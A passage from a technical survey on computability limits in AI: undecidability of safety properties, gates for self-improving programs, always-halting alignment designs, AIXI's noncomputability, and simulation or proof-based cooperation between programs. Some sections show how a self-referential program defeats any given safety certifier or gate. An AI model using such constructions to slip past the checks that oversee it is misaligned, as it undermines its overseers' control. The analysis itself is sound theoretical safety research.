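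Pérez-Acle proves a version for programs with visible actions. A property of visible behaviour is semidecidable exactly when a program can list finite records of actions such that a program has the property whenever its behaviour begins with one of those records, and only then. "Opens the safe" passes this test, because we can list every finite record in which the safe opens. A property can fail it in two ways:

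- A program can lose the property by doing more. A program that has done nothing so far satisfies "never opens the safe", but may open it in the next step.
- The property may require infinitely many things. "Answers every customer" fails because a finite record covers only finitely many customers.

If a rule about visible behaviour separates some programs from others, no program can confirm every case on the side that includes programs that never do anything visible. For any program p and any program q on the other side, we can build a program that silently runs p and then behaves like q if p halts. The new program stays silent forever exactly when p never halts, so confirming that it belongs on the silent side would confirm that p never halts, which no program can do for every such p.

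Sometimes neither a property nor its negation is semidecidable. In Pérez-Acle's example of confidentiality, a program receives a secret bit and must publish the same report whether the bit is 0 or 1. No program can confirm every case of compliance, because two reports that have matched so far may differ later. No program can confirm every leak either. Suppose a program publishes a 0 immediately if the secret is 0, but first runs an arbitrary program p if the secret is 1, and publishes a 0 only after p halts. The two reports differ exactly when p never halts.

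This assumes an observer who sees what the program publishes but not when. If the program has to act in every cycle and the observer counts cycles, any two runs that differ will differ in some particular cycle, so another program can find every leak by running both versions side by side. But by this standard, the program also leaks if it takes longer to answer for one secret than for the other.

### What we can still prove

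We can still prove that a particular agent behaves well. An agent that presses the button only if it finds an odd number whose square is even will never press it, and the proof takes one line. The bbchallenge collaboration proved that millions of Turing machines never halt, and many of those proofs are much harder.

But no single proof system is enough to decide every agent's future behaviour. Bédard shows that for any sound system whose proofs a program can check, there is a program that never halts but that the system cannot prove never halts. Otherwise we could decide whether any program halts by running it while searching for a proof that it never does.

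Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a safe program that a given certifier misses, provided the certifier never approves an unsafe one. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the certifier approved the program, the program would open the safe and the certifier would be wrong. So there is no certificate, the search never ends, and the program is safe. The program is only a fixed amount longer than the certifier.

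Designers can avoid much of the problem by using a restricted programming language or accepting only programs that come with a proof of safety. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a simple checker can verify a proof about a very complicated program. However, these restrictions also exclude some safe programs. Pérez-Acle argues that this can be acceptable, because a gatekeeper only needs a list that includes every program it must allow and none it must refuse. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, difficult cases were rare, and the difficulties came mainly from programs designed to cause them.

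If a deterministic agent and environment have finite memory, every question in the table is decidable. By the repeated-state argument, the pair ends up in a loop, and the agent takes an action infinitely often exactly when that action occurs in the loop. In the first worked example, the agent's last action and percept are both 1 after cycle 1 and again after cycle 5. Those two bits determine everything that follows, so the agent's actions repeat 1, 1, 0, 0 forever.

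### The cost of checking

Any question about the first T steps is decidable, because a program can run the agent for T steps and check the result. Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct method can be much faster in every case. Suppose a checker reads a program's code and always decides correctly, in far fewer than T steps, whether the program will open the safe within T steps. We can write a program that runs the checker on its own code, opens the safe if the verdict is "won't open", and otherwise does nothing. The checker is wrong about this program whichever verdict it gives.

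Apart from a fixed part that includes the checker, the program contains only the number T, which takes about log T bits to write. A checker that is always right must therefore spend nearly T steps on some programs of about log T bits.

The finite memory of real computers helps a checker only to a limited extent. A program with m bits of memory can go through 2ᵐ states before it repeats one, so a checker that is right about all such programs needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some of them. It also needs about as much memory as the programs it checks, apart from an amount that depends on the length of its own code. A faster or smaller checker can still be useful, but in some cases it has to answer "don't know" or be wrong.

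### Predicting AI systems

Several authors apply these theorems to AI, and some claim more than the theorems support. The halting theorem rules out only a predictor that works for every program, but *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) claims that computers are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them". A program can predict, without running the code, that code which multiplies its input by 0 and prints the result will print 0. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, likewise notes that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues applies "only for arbitrary programs".

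Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, claims that any truly autonomous system raises undecidable questions about its future. The paper's definition of autonomy requires an internal state that doesn't depend only on the current input, actions that depend partly on this state, and the ability to read and change the environment. A thermostat with a timer meets all three conditions. To derive undecidability, Azadi also assumes that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals, and uses the environment as a Turing machine's infinite tape. If the agent's memory and the environment are both finite, we can decide their future behaviour using the repeated-state argument. Azadi acknowledges in a lemma that questions about finite automata are decidable.

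*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) similarly claims that any sufficiently expressive AI system will display undecidable behaviour. But a system that can run any program may spend all its time running one that is easy to predict. Its generality makes some family of questions about it undecidable, but doesn't make its behaviour on a given task unpredictable.

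### Programs that improve themselves

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI system that proposes changes to itself and a gate that must accept or reject each one. In the paper's simplest case, a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on a particular input, and 0 otherwise. The current program scores 0, so the gate should accept exactly the replacements that score 1. But a replacement can run the gate on its own code and output 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong in both cases.

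The paper describes this result as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but extends it in two ways. First, the gate can't reliably pick one improvement from a list of proposals. The list can contain a program that outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 if it doesn't, along with others that are no better than the current program. Second, the result still holds if the gate can toss coins and be wrong with probability at most 1/3. If such a gate always halts, it can make only finitely many sequences of tosses on a given input, so an ordinary program could try them all and give the more probable answer.

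A step limit removes the impossibility. If the score depends only on the first T steps and there are finitely many proposals, the gate can run each proposal for T steps and choose the best. A proposal that starts by running this gate will use up its own T steps before the gate returns a result. But the chosen proposal is guaranteed to be best only on the T-step score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes in which the T-step score rises every time while the true score falls.

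### Machines that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. Here, a system is aligned if a given "judge" program approves all its outputs. They propose building systems only from components with proven properties and making sure that every system halts. One of their designs runs the judge on each output and replaces any output that fails with one known to pass. This works for any model that halts, provided the judge is right.

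They also note that a language model that stops after a fixed number of words always halts, but an agent that calls the model in a loop may not. They propose a counter that stops the whole agent after a set number of steps. Their other suggestion, a penalty that grows with time until it outweighs any reward, is weaker because it works only if the agent acts to maximise its score.

Some properties of a program's behaviour are undecidable even when the program is guaranteed to halt, so Melo and colleagues overstate when they write that making halting decidable also makes other non-trivial properties decidable. For any program p, we can write a second program that takes a number n, runs p for n steps, and outputs "bad" if p has halted by then and "good" if it hasn't. The second program halts on every input, but it outputs "bad" on some input exactly when p halts. No program can decide, for every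 p, whether p halts, so none can decide whether the second program ever outputs "bad".

The claim is correct if there is one step limit for all inputs. A program that always stops within T steps can read at most T symbols of its input, so only finitely many cases need checking. The claim is also correct for inputs of a fixed length, which Melo and colleagues assume in their main example. They concede that checking every case may take far too long, and that halting makes it possible to decide whether a system is aligned but does not make it aligned.

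### Does the difficulty come back?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that limiting AI systems to finite machines does not remove the problem. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about first-order logic, whose statements can describe finite structures such as a grid recording each step of a computation. For any Turing machine, we can write a statement that is true in some finite structure exactly when the machine halts. No program can therefore confirm every statement that is true in all finite structures, so no general method can certify safety on finite hardware of every possible size.

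This is correct, but allowing "every possible size" reintroduces the infinity that Melo and colleagues removed. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that safety is decidable for any one finite structure. It is also decidable for all structures up to a given size, because there are finitely many of them. Trakhtenbrot's theorem therefore doesn't apply if a designer sets a maximum size, though checking the structures still takes computation.

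Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a self-modifying system can't keep a certificate of safety. The argument uses Rice's theorem to show that, for some ways of modifying programs, no method can decide for every program whether the next modification will preserve its safety status. The result assumes unlimited memory. If the system and all its later versions must fit in a fixed amount of memory, rewriting its code is another change of state, and the repeated-state argument applies to every future version.

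Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this theorem that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, but this doesn't follow, even with unlimited memory. Suppose each version of a program outputs a single number, and a version is safe if its number is positive. Each modification adds 2 to the output if it is odd and replaces it with 0 if it is even. A program that starts with 1 will then output 3, 5, 7 and so on. It never stops changing, but we can easily prove that every version is safe. The modification rule satisfies all the conditions of the theorem, which still holds because no program can tell what an arbitrary starting program will output, if anything.

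### A theorem about agents with a budget

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines artificial general intelligence relative to a set of tasks, the probability of each task, a measure of performance and a budget for resources such as time and memory. Majumdar uses Rice's theorem to argue that no program can decide which agents meet this definition, and therefore that no agent can reliably certify its own generality or that of its successors.

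But Rice's theorem applies to all programs, including those that run forever, while Majumdar's definition covers only agents that stay within the budget. The theorem's proof builds a program that runs an arbitrary program p to completion before doing anything else. That program may exceed any budget, so the definition doesn't cover it.

The result is false in simple cases. Suppose there are finitely many tasks with known rational probabilities, the environments and scores are computable, and every agent is deterministic and must stop within a fixed step limit. A program can then run any agent on every task, calculate its scores exactly, and determine whether it meets the definition. The question can become undecidable again if there are infinitely many tasks and the step limit grows with the task, because an agent could run p for n steps on task n and fail the task if p has halted by then.

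## Which environments do general theories of agents allow, and what does the choice cost?

A theory about acting in an unknown environment has to specify which environments are possible, and this set is called its environment class. A larger class makes it less likely that the agent will face an environment the theory doesn't cover, but it also makes learning harder. If the class includes every computable environment, no program can learn to do well in all of them.

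### Five classes

Most work on reinforcement learning assumes a finite Markov decision process. Such an environment has finitely many states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Unlike in a general POMDP, the agent always sees the current state.

The next class contains every computable environment, however much of the history its percepts depend on.

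Marcus Hutter's theory of universal agents allows a slightly larger class, the lower semicomputable environments. Given the agent's actions, a program can estimate the probability of any sequence of percepts from such an environment. The estimates rise toward the true value, but there may be no way to compute how close they are. The probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the chance that no further percept ever arrives. For example, an environment that runs program n to completion before sending its nth percept stops sending percepts if program n never halts.

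In the fourth class, a program's estimates may go up and down as long as they eventually settle. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* studies such universes, each described by a finite program that may revise each part of its output finitely many times. The fifth class contains all environments.

| Environment class | What every member has | Includes the halting quiz? | Main cost |
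|---|---|---|---|
| Finite Markov decision processes | Finitely many states, all visible | No | Excludes worlds with hidden states or unlimited memory |
| Computable | A program that gives the probabilities | No | No computable agent learns to do well in every member |
| Lower semicomputable | A program whose estimates only rise | No | An environment may stop answering |
| Limit computable | A program whose estimates eventually settle | Yes | Even a revising program can't learn every member |
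| All environments | Nothing in common | Yes | Most members have no pattern to learn |

The halting quiz falls just outside the third class. The quiz always returns a percept, so the probabilities of the possible percepts add up to exactly 1. If a program could approximate these probabilities from below, it could run until its estimates added up to more than 0.99, and each estimate would then be within 0.01 of the true value. The program could therefore emulate the quiz, which is impossible. The same argument shows that any lower semicomputable environment that always returns a percept is computable, a fact Leike and Hutter use.

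The first class lies inside the second only if the probabilities are computable numbers. For example, a coin needs just one state, but suppose the nth binary digit of its probability of heads is 1 exactly when program n halts. No program can emulate this coin, because such a program could be used to approximate the probability closely enough to determine which programs halt.

### Scoring an agent in every computable environment

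In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The sum runs over the computable environments μ in which the total reward can never exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter defend this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

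Suppose an environment gives a reward of 2^(−k) in cycle k if the agent's action differs from its previous one. The first action counts as a change. An agent that always switches receives 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, while an agent that always repeats its first action receives 1/2. If the environment's shortest program has 20 bits, this environment adds about one two-millionth to the difference between the agents' scores.

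The formula can't cover all environments, because K(μ) is undefined if μ has no program. The halting quiz therefore has no weight. No other choice of weights can give every environment a positive weight, because there are uncountably many environments. If the weights add up to at most 1, at most two environments can have a weight of 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on, so only countably many can have a positive weight. Legg and Hutter add that a computer can't test an agent in a noncomputable environment, and that most such environments have little structure to learn.

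These arguments rule out the class of all environments, but they don't require restricting it to the computable ones. The halting quiz, for example, is noncomputable but has a short description and plenty of structure. If we allowed programs to use a halting oracle, the quiz would receive a weight, though the harder quiz about whether programs halt on every input still wouldn't. Legg and Hutter allow for such a change if anyone discovers a physical process that no Turing machine can compute.

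Even for computable environments, no program can calculate the weights exactly, because K is noncomputable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that this makes a practical test hard to build. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a measure of complexity that also counts running time.

Another difficulty is that no program can list programs for exactly the computable environments, as Lattimore and Hutter (2011) note in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. If a program could, we could use its list, as before, to compute an environment whose nth percept is the reverse of the nth environment's nth percept. This environment would be computable but missing from the list. A program can list all programs, but some of those will stop producing percepts.

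*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The weights also depend on the universal machine that runs the programs. Changing the machine changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, but 20 extra bits reduce a weight by a factor of about a million. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that the measure is "entirely subjective".

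### Solomonoff's prior and AIXI

Ray Solomonoff proposed a similar weighting in the 1960s for predicting sequences. Imagine feeding coin tosses to a universal machine as its program. Solomonoff's prior, M(x), is the probability that the output begins with the string x. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes it as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum includes each shortest stretch of input p that makes the machine print x, whatever it prints afterwards. To predict the next bit after x, we divide M(x1) by M(x).

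Suppose we have seen 1111 and only two programs fit. One has 5 bits and prints 1 forever, and the other has 8 bits and prints four 1s followed by 0s. Their weights are 2^(−5) = 1/32 and 2^(−8) = 1/256, so the probability that the next bit is 1 is 8/9. But infinitely many programs fit any data. A program can approach M(x), the total weight of the programs that fit x, from below by running all programs side by side and adding 2^(−length of p) when a program p has printed x.

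If a computable process generates the data, predictions made with M converge to the true probabilities. Leike and Hutter cite a result that a predictor using M makes at most about E + c√E mistakes, where c is a constant and E is the number of mistakes made by a predictor that knows the process.

An agent's percepts also depend on its actions. The universal mixture, ξ, therefore averages over environments:

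ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ_ν w_ν ν(percepts | actions).

Here ν ranges over all lower semicomputable environments, and each weight w_ν is positive, usually 2^(−K(ν)). The mixture is also lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the class it averages over.

This class includes random environments, but we can get the same kind of mixture from deterministic programs alone, as Sunehag and Hutter (2011) explain in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*. For example, a short program that copies the rest of its random input to its output behaves like a fair coin.

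AIXI is the agent that maximises its expected reward according to ξ. If its life ends after cycle m, its action in cycle k is the one that achieves the first maximum in

max over aₖ, Σ over eₖ, ..., max over aₘ, Σ over eₘ of (rₖ + ... + rₘ) ξ(e₁...eₘ | a₁...aₘ),

where a is an action, e a percept and r the reward in that percept. The calculation resembles Min-Max in chess, except that it averages over the environment's possible responses instead of assuming the worst one.

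For example, suppose one cycle remains and two programs fit the history. The first is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for "left" and 0 for "right". The second is 12 bits long and gives the opposite rewards. The first has four times the weight, so "left" has an expected reward of 4/5 and AIXI chooses it.

### An environment that runs the agent

No program can learn to do well in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter give a short proof:

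1. Suppose a program computes an agent's policy π, with two possible actions, "up" and "down".
2. Build an environment that runs π on the history so far. If the agent takes the action that π prescribes, it receives 0. If it takes the other action, it receives 1.
3. The environment is computable because π is.
4. An agent that follows π receives 0 in every cycle, although a reward of 1 was always available.

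The environment doesn't need to be malicious or complicated. It is only slightly longer than the agent's own program.

The same construction defeats any computable predictor. Laplace's rule, for instance, estimates the probability that the next bit is 1 by adding 1 to the number of 1s so far and dividing by the number of bits so far plus 2. Suppose each next bit is 0 when this estimate is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The estimates are 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, so the sequence alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. Laplace's rule never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, though the pattern is obvious. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses such a sequence to show that M is noncomputable.

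Lattimore and Hutter leave open whether a program with a source of randomness could succeed, though they doubt it. Such an agent fails if a program can compute the probabilities of its actions, because another program can then estimate them to within 0.1 and reward only the action that seems less likely. The agent receives at most 0.6 per cycle on average, while the best policy receives 1.

AIXI escapes this trap only because it is noncomputable. An environment built to oppose it would be noncomputable too, so it would lie outside the class. Leike and Hutter turn this around to prove that AIXI is noncomputable for every universal machine:

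1. Suppose a program computes AIXI's actions. Build an environment that pays 0 as long as the agent follows that program, and 1 in every cycle from the first deviation onwards.
2. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight w in the mixture.
3. AIXI follows its own policy, receives only 0s and learns to expect them. Its expected future reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, eventually falls below w.
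4. The environment has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight is still at least w. Deviating would therefore have an expected value of at least w.
5. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected value, so it should deviate, which contradicts the assumption that it follows the program.

### Doing well in the long run

Lattimore and Hutter also ask whether a noncomputable policy could eventually do well in every deterministic computable environment. They measure the gap between the policy's expected discounted future reward and the best achievable from the same history. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap approaches 0. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time approaches 0, which allows infinitely many serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

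No deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal under any computable discounting. In an environment where "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0, a strongly optimal policy must eventually stop playing long runs of "down". But in a second, otherwise identical environment, a long enough run of "down" after that time makes every later "down" give a reward of 1. The policy never plays such a run, so it can't distinguish the two environments and keeps getting 1/2.

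A noncomputable agent can achieve the weaker goal if the weight of rewards falls by a fixed percentage in every cycle. Lattimore and Hutter's agent goes through a list of environments, picks the first one that fits its history, and acts as if it were the true one. In cycle k it also has a 1/k chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log k cycles. It would start about 14 bursts in its first million cycles. Exploration never stops, but it takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time.

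Whether any policy can be even weakly optimal depends on how future rewards are discounted. If the reward in cycle k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), an agent of age k plans roughly k cycles ahead. To discover a reward that takes that long to unlock, it would have to spend a fixed share of its life exploring. Lattimore and Hutter prove that under this discounting no policy, computable or not, is even weakly optimal.

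Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of computable random environments, because it can stop exploring too soon. Leike shows that a randomised agent can do better with Thompson sampling, which picks an environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs and then follows, for a while, the best policy for that environment. Averaged over the random choices, the agent's expected future reward converges to the best achievable.

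An agent can meet these guarantees and still do badly. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out that an agent that falls into a trap still counts as optimal if no policy could do better from inside the trap.

### Why ties are difficult

Leike and Hutter use the arithmetical hierarchy to measure how far these agents are from being computable. They begin with an agent that knows its environment, which is computable and always responds. This agent can compute a policy whose value is within any chosen ε > 0 of the best possible. Rewards far enough in the future hardly affect an action's value, so a program can estimate the value of each action closely enough and choose the action with the highest estimate.

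Exactly optimal behaviour can be noncomputable even here, because a program may be unable to tell whether two actions are tied. Suppose that in cycle n, "left" pays 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise pays 0. The probability for "right" depends on program n:

- If program n halts at step t with output 1, the probability is 1/2 + 2^(−t−1).
- If it halts at step t with output 0, the probability is 1/2 − 2^(−t−1).
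- Otherwise the probability is 1/2.

This environment is computable, because running program n for t steps determines the probability to within 2^(−t−1). But no computable policy is exactly optimal in it. For any computable policy, we can write a program that finds its own number n and computes the policy's action in cycle n after some fixed history. The program then outputs 0 if the action is "right" and 1 if it is "left", which makes the policy's action the worse one.

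A program that can revise its answer can handle this. It starts with "left", the choice for a tie, and switches to "right" if further computation shows that "right" is better. Exact optimality in a known computable environment is therefore limit computable.

The problem is harder for AIXI because a program can only keep revising its estimates of the actions' values, without knowing how accurate they are. If two actions have equal values, the program may forever switch between estimating a slightly higher value for "left" and a slightly higher value for "right".

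Accepting a small loss solves this. The program keeps its current choice until another action has an estimated value more than ε/2 higher. Once every estimate is within ε/8 of the true value, each switch improves the true value by at least ε/4. Because values lie between 0 and 1, the program eventually stops switching, and its final choice is within ε of the best. Using smaller tolerances in later cycles keeps the total loss below ε too. Leike and Hutter show that ε can shrink towards 0 over time at any computable rate.

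### Environments that end

The infinite horizon creates a second difficulty. Hutter's original infinite-horizon definition of AIXI counts rewards only in histories that never end, so to apply it we have to know which environments will keep responding forever. This is like determining whether a program halts on every input, which even a program that can revise its answers can't always get right.

The original definition also leads to odd choices. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. Under this definition, the reward of 1 does not count, so the agent chooses the 0.01.

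Leike and Hutter define value recursively, as the next reward plus the expected value of whatever follows, if anything does. Unlike the definition it replaces, this one counts rewards from histories that later end. As a program finds more possible histories, its running total can only grow, so it can approach the true total from below. To get the value of an action, the program divides this total by the probability of the history so far, which it can also approach from below. The ratio of the two estimates may rise and fall, but it converges to the action's value.

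The table gives the results for an endless future. Δₙ means both Σₙ and Πₙ, so Δ₁ means computable and Δ₂ means limit computable. A program that revises its answers would need a halting oracle to reach Δ₃ and a still stronger oracle to reach Δ₄.

| What we want to compute | Level that is enough | Known obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's prior, M(x) | Σ₁ | Not computable |
| A prediction from the prior | Δ₂ | Not computable |
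| AIXI, original definition, exact | Δ₄ | Not limit computable for some universal machines |
| AIXI, original definition, within ε | Δ₃ | Not limit computable for some universal machines and some ε |
| AIXI, recursive definition, exact | Δ₃ | Not computable |
| AIXI, recursive definition, within ε | Δ₂ | Not computable for some universal machines and some ε |
| Agent that knows a computable environment, exact | Δ₂ | Not computable in some environments |
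| Agent that knows a computable environment, within ε | Δ₁ | None |

In 2009, Hutter described AIXI's actions as limit computable for an agent with a fixed lifetime. The later analysis doesn't refute this, but it places the exact finite-lifetime agent only at Δ₃, because actions can tie in value. The proofs that AIXI is not limit computable apply to the original definition with an infinite horizon.

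Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary computer could approach it. Their approximate version of AIXI meets this standard, as does a weakly asymptotically optimal agent they describe in their second paper. But as with the program that drafts the halting quiz, there is no general way to tell when a limit-computable agent's choice of action is final, and a real agent has to act by some deadline.

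### The case for a smaller class

Finite Markov decision processes allow the strongest guarantees. Leike cites a bound on how much reward a learner loses compared with the best policy when every state remains reachable. The loss over t steps grows roughly as the square root of t, so the average loss per step approaches 0. But the algorithms usually need to visit every state many times, which is impossible when a state is a whole screen of a video game. Dobrev's chess world isn't in this class if the agent's percepts count as the states, because the agent sees only one square at a time and that square doesn't reveal the rest of the board.

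A somewhat larger class of environments can still have a computable learner. Lattimore and Hutter show that a program with a source of random bits can run their exploring agent if the environments in the class can be listed by a program and each one always produces an output. Finite-state processes with deterministic moves and rational rewards form such a class.

Lattimore and Hutter argue for the full computable class on the grounds that the universe itself may be computable, apart from random noise. They also doubt that the opposing environment matters much in practice, since the world is not generally adversarial, though they concede that an environment containing another learner could lead to an arms race. Sunehag and Hutter defend computability as a requirement on predictions. They hold that anyone who guesses how a sequence will continue should supply a program that produces the guess.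 This defence needs no claim about physics, but the method is still noncomputable because choosing the program requires Solomonoff's noncomputable weights.

A class this large also makes Pareto optimality useless for comparing policies. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because for any policy, however foolish, some computable environment rewards exactly that behaviour. AIXI's choices therefore depend heavily on the weights it gives to environments. If they strongly favour an environment that gives no further reward once the agent deviates from some lazy routine, AIXI may never try anything else.

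### The case for a larger class

The limit-computable environments include the halting quiz, so under a theory that uses them an agent can be rewarded for recognising the quiz. But the diagonal argument also applies at this level, because if an agent's policy is limit computable, so is the environment that predicts the agent's next action and rewards the other action. A learner for the whole class must therefore be further from computable than the environments in it. Hutter's class avoids this in one respect, because it contains its own mixture, but AIXI is still noncomputable.

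Including all environments removes any reason to prefer one policy over another. If we treat them impartially, as though a separate coin toss decided the reward after every possible history, past percepts carry no information about future ones, and every policy has an expected reward of 1/2 in every cycle.

### Computable substitutes

In *The AI Definition and a Program Which Satisfies this Definition*, Dobrev (2022) accepts that the ideal agent is noncomputable and defines AI as a computable policy whose average result is close enough to the ideal agent's. The ideal agent follows the policy with the best average result over all worlds that Turing machines with k states can produce, in the limit as k grows. All machines of the same size have equal weight, but simple worlds count for more because more machines produce them.

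Dobrev also describes a program meant to satisfy the definition. It searches for the simplest machines that fit the history, limits each one to 1,000k steps per cycle, and evaluates what would happen over the next h cycles. Dobrev conjectures, but does not prove, that the program's results approach those of the ideal policy as h increases.

This conjecture is consistent with the diagonal argument, because the world that defeats a particular program may have very little weight in the average. But the argument refutes Dobrev's claim that such an agent will cope in any world without fatal errors. In the world that defeats a computable agent, no error is fatal, since the agent could earn a reward at any time by choosing the other action, but it never chooses that action.

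Dobrev also conjectures that the definition doesn't depend on the language used to describe worlds. This is doubtful for a language like Dobrev's extension of chess, in which a short rule can refer to halting. If the halting quiz has a short description in such a language, the ideal policy should learn to answer it correctly, but the quiz has no weight in a language that describes only computable worlds.

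AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, runs only programs of at most l bits and gives each at most t steps per cycle. Hutter proves that it is at least as good, in a certain formal sense, as any other agent within the same limits. But it needs about t × 2^l steps per cycle, which is about 10³⁰ times the limit for a single program when l is 100.

Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, identifies three obstacles to computing AIXI: candidate programs may run forever, there are infinitely many of them, and the calculation uses real numbers. Katayama's agent, UCAI, deals with them as follows:

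- It describes environments in a programming language in which every program halts, such as a typed lambda calculus.
- It puts no limit on the length of programs. The weights of very long programs add up to almost nothing, so it can calculate the value of each action to any precision.
- It adds random digits to the far end of each weight, so that with probability 1 no two actions have exactly the same value.

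UCAI allows more environments than AIXItl, because it describes them in a language whose programs all halt but can simulate any Turing machine with a time limit. But it doesn't allow every computable environment. A program can list all the programs in the language and run each one to completion, so a diagonal argument produces a computable environment that the language can't express.

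## What happens when the environment contains other agents?

An environment can defeat any computable learner by running the learner's own program. If two players try this on each other, both may compute forever without acting.

### Two programs that wait for each other

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose each player is a program that has the other's code and runs it to predict the other's choice. The first program then makes the same choice, and the second makes the opposite one. But to run the second program, the first has to run a copy of itself, which runs another copy of the second, and so on forever, so neither program ever chooses.

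Each program is a few lines long and works against any opponent that chooses without simulating it. This problem differs from the halting quiz, where every history has a correct next percept but no program computes all of them. Here the first action never happens, so an emulator has no history to get right or wrong.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, point out that two deterministic players can't both predict each other correctly in this game. If the first player chooses heads, the second predicts this and chooses tails, but then the first should have predicted tails and chosen it too. Unlimited computing power doesn't remove this problem. Nor does a halting oracle, which lets a machine predict ordinary programs but not, in general, another machine that uses the same oracle.

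### Ways to break the loop

The simplest remedy is a time limit. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose a program simulates its opponent for up to a million steps, cooperates if the simulated opponent cooperates within that limit, and otherwise defects. This program always acts. But when it plays a copy of itself, neither program can finish simulating the other within a million steps, so both defect without having predicted the other's action.

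A program can also stop simulating at random. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe an earlier program of Oesterheld's that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, they start a chain of simulations that ends when one program cooperates without simulating. Each program above it copies that choice, so both players cooperate. The chain ends with probability 1, and if ε is 1/10, it contains ten programs on average.

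With three players, a program that simulates both opponents starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, or 1.8 in this example. The number of simulations tends to grow, so the process may never finish. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates the others with shortened lists, so the count falls at each level until it reaches zero.

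This method can sustain any average payoffs that the game allows, as long as each player gets more than the others could force it down to. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't sustain every outcome that independent players could otherwise reach. The method also has to detect programs that use private randomness. By Rice's theorem, no program can always tell whether another program's output depends on private random numbers, so Cooper and colleagues check only whether the other program reads them.

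Another approach uses proof instead of simulation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) introduces FairBot, an agent that cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate rather than wait for each other because of Löb's theorem, which states that if Peano arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it also proves φ.

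1. Let φ be the statement that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself.
2. If φ is provable, FairBot cooperates with its copy, so φ is true.
3. Peano arithmetic can prove step 2, because it follows from FairBot's definition.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves φ, so the two FairBots cooperate.

A program can't follow FairBot's rule by searching for a proof, because the search never ends if there isn't one. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) therefore limits the length of the proofs that FairBot checks. The paper proves a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which implies that two copies of FairBot cooperate if this limit is large enough, whereas the simulators with a time limit run out of time and defect.

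*Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of cooperation by computer. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs of further results, including that no opponent can exploit the bounded program by defecting while it cooperates. This is because the program cooperates only after a sound system has proved that the opponent will too. The main practical weakness, which Cooper and colleagues point out, is that it may be impossible to prove anything about an opponent such as a large neural network. Simulating an opponent, by contrast, only requires being able to run it.

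### Two AIXI agents

AIXI treats its opponent as part of an unknown environment and doesn't run the opponent's code. If the opponent and the game are both computable, as with Dobrev's chess opponent, then the environment is computable too and belongs to the class of environments AIXI considers.

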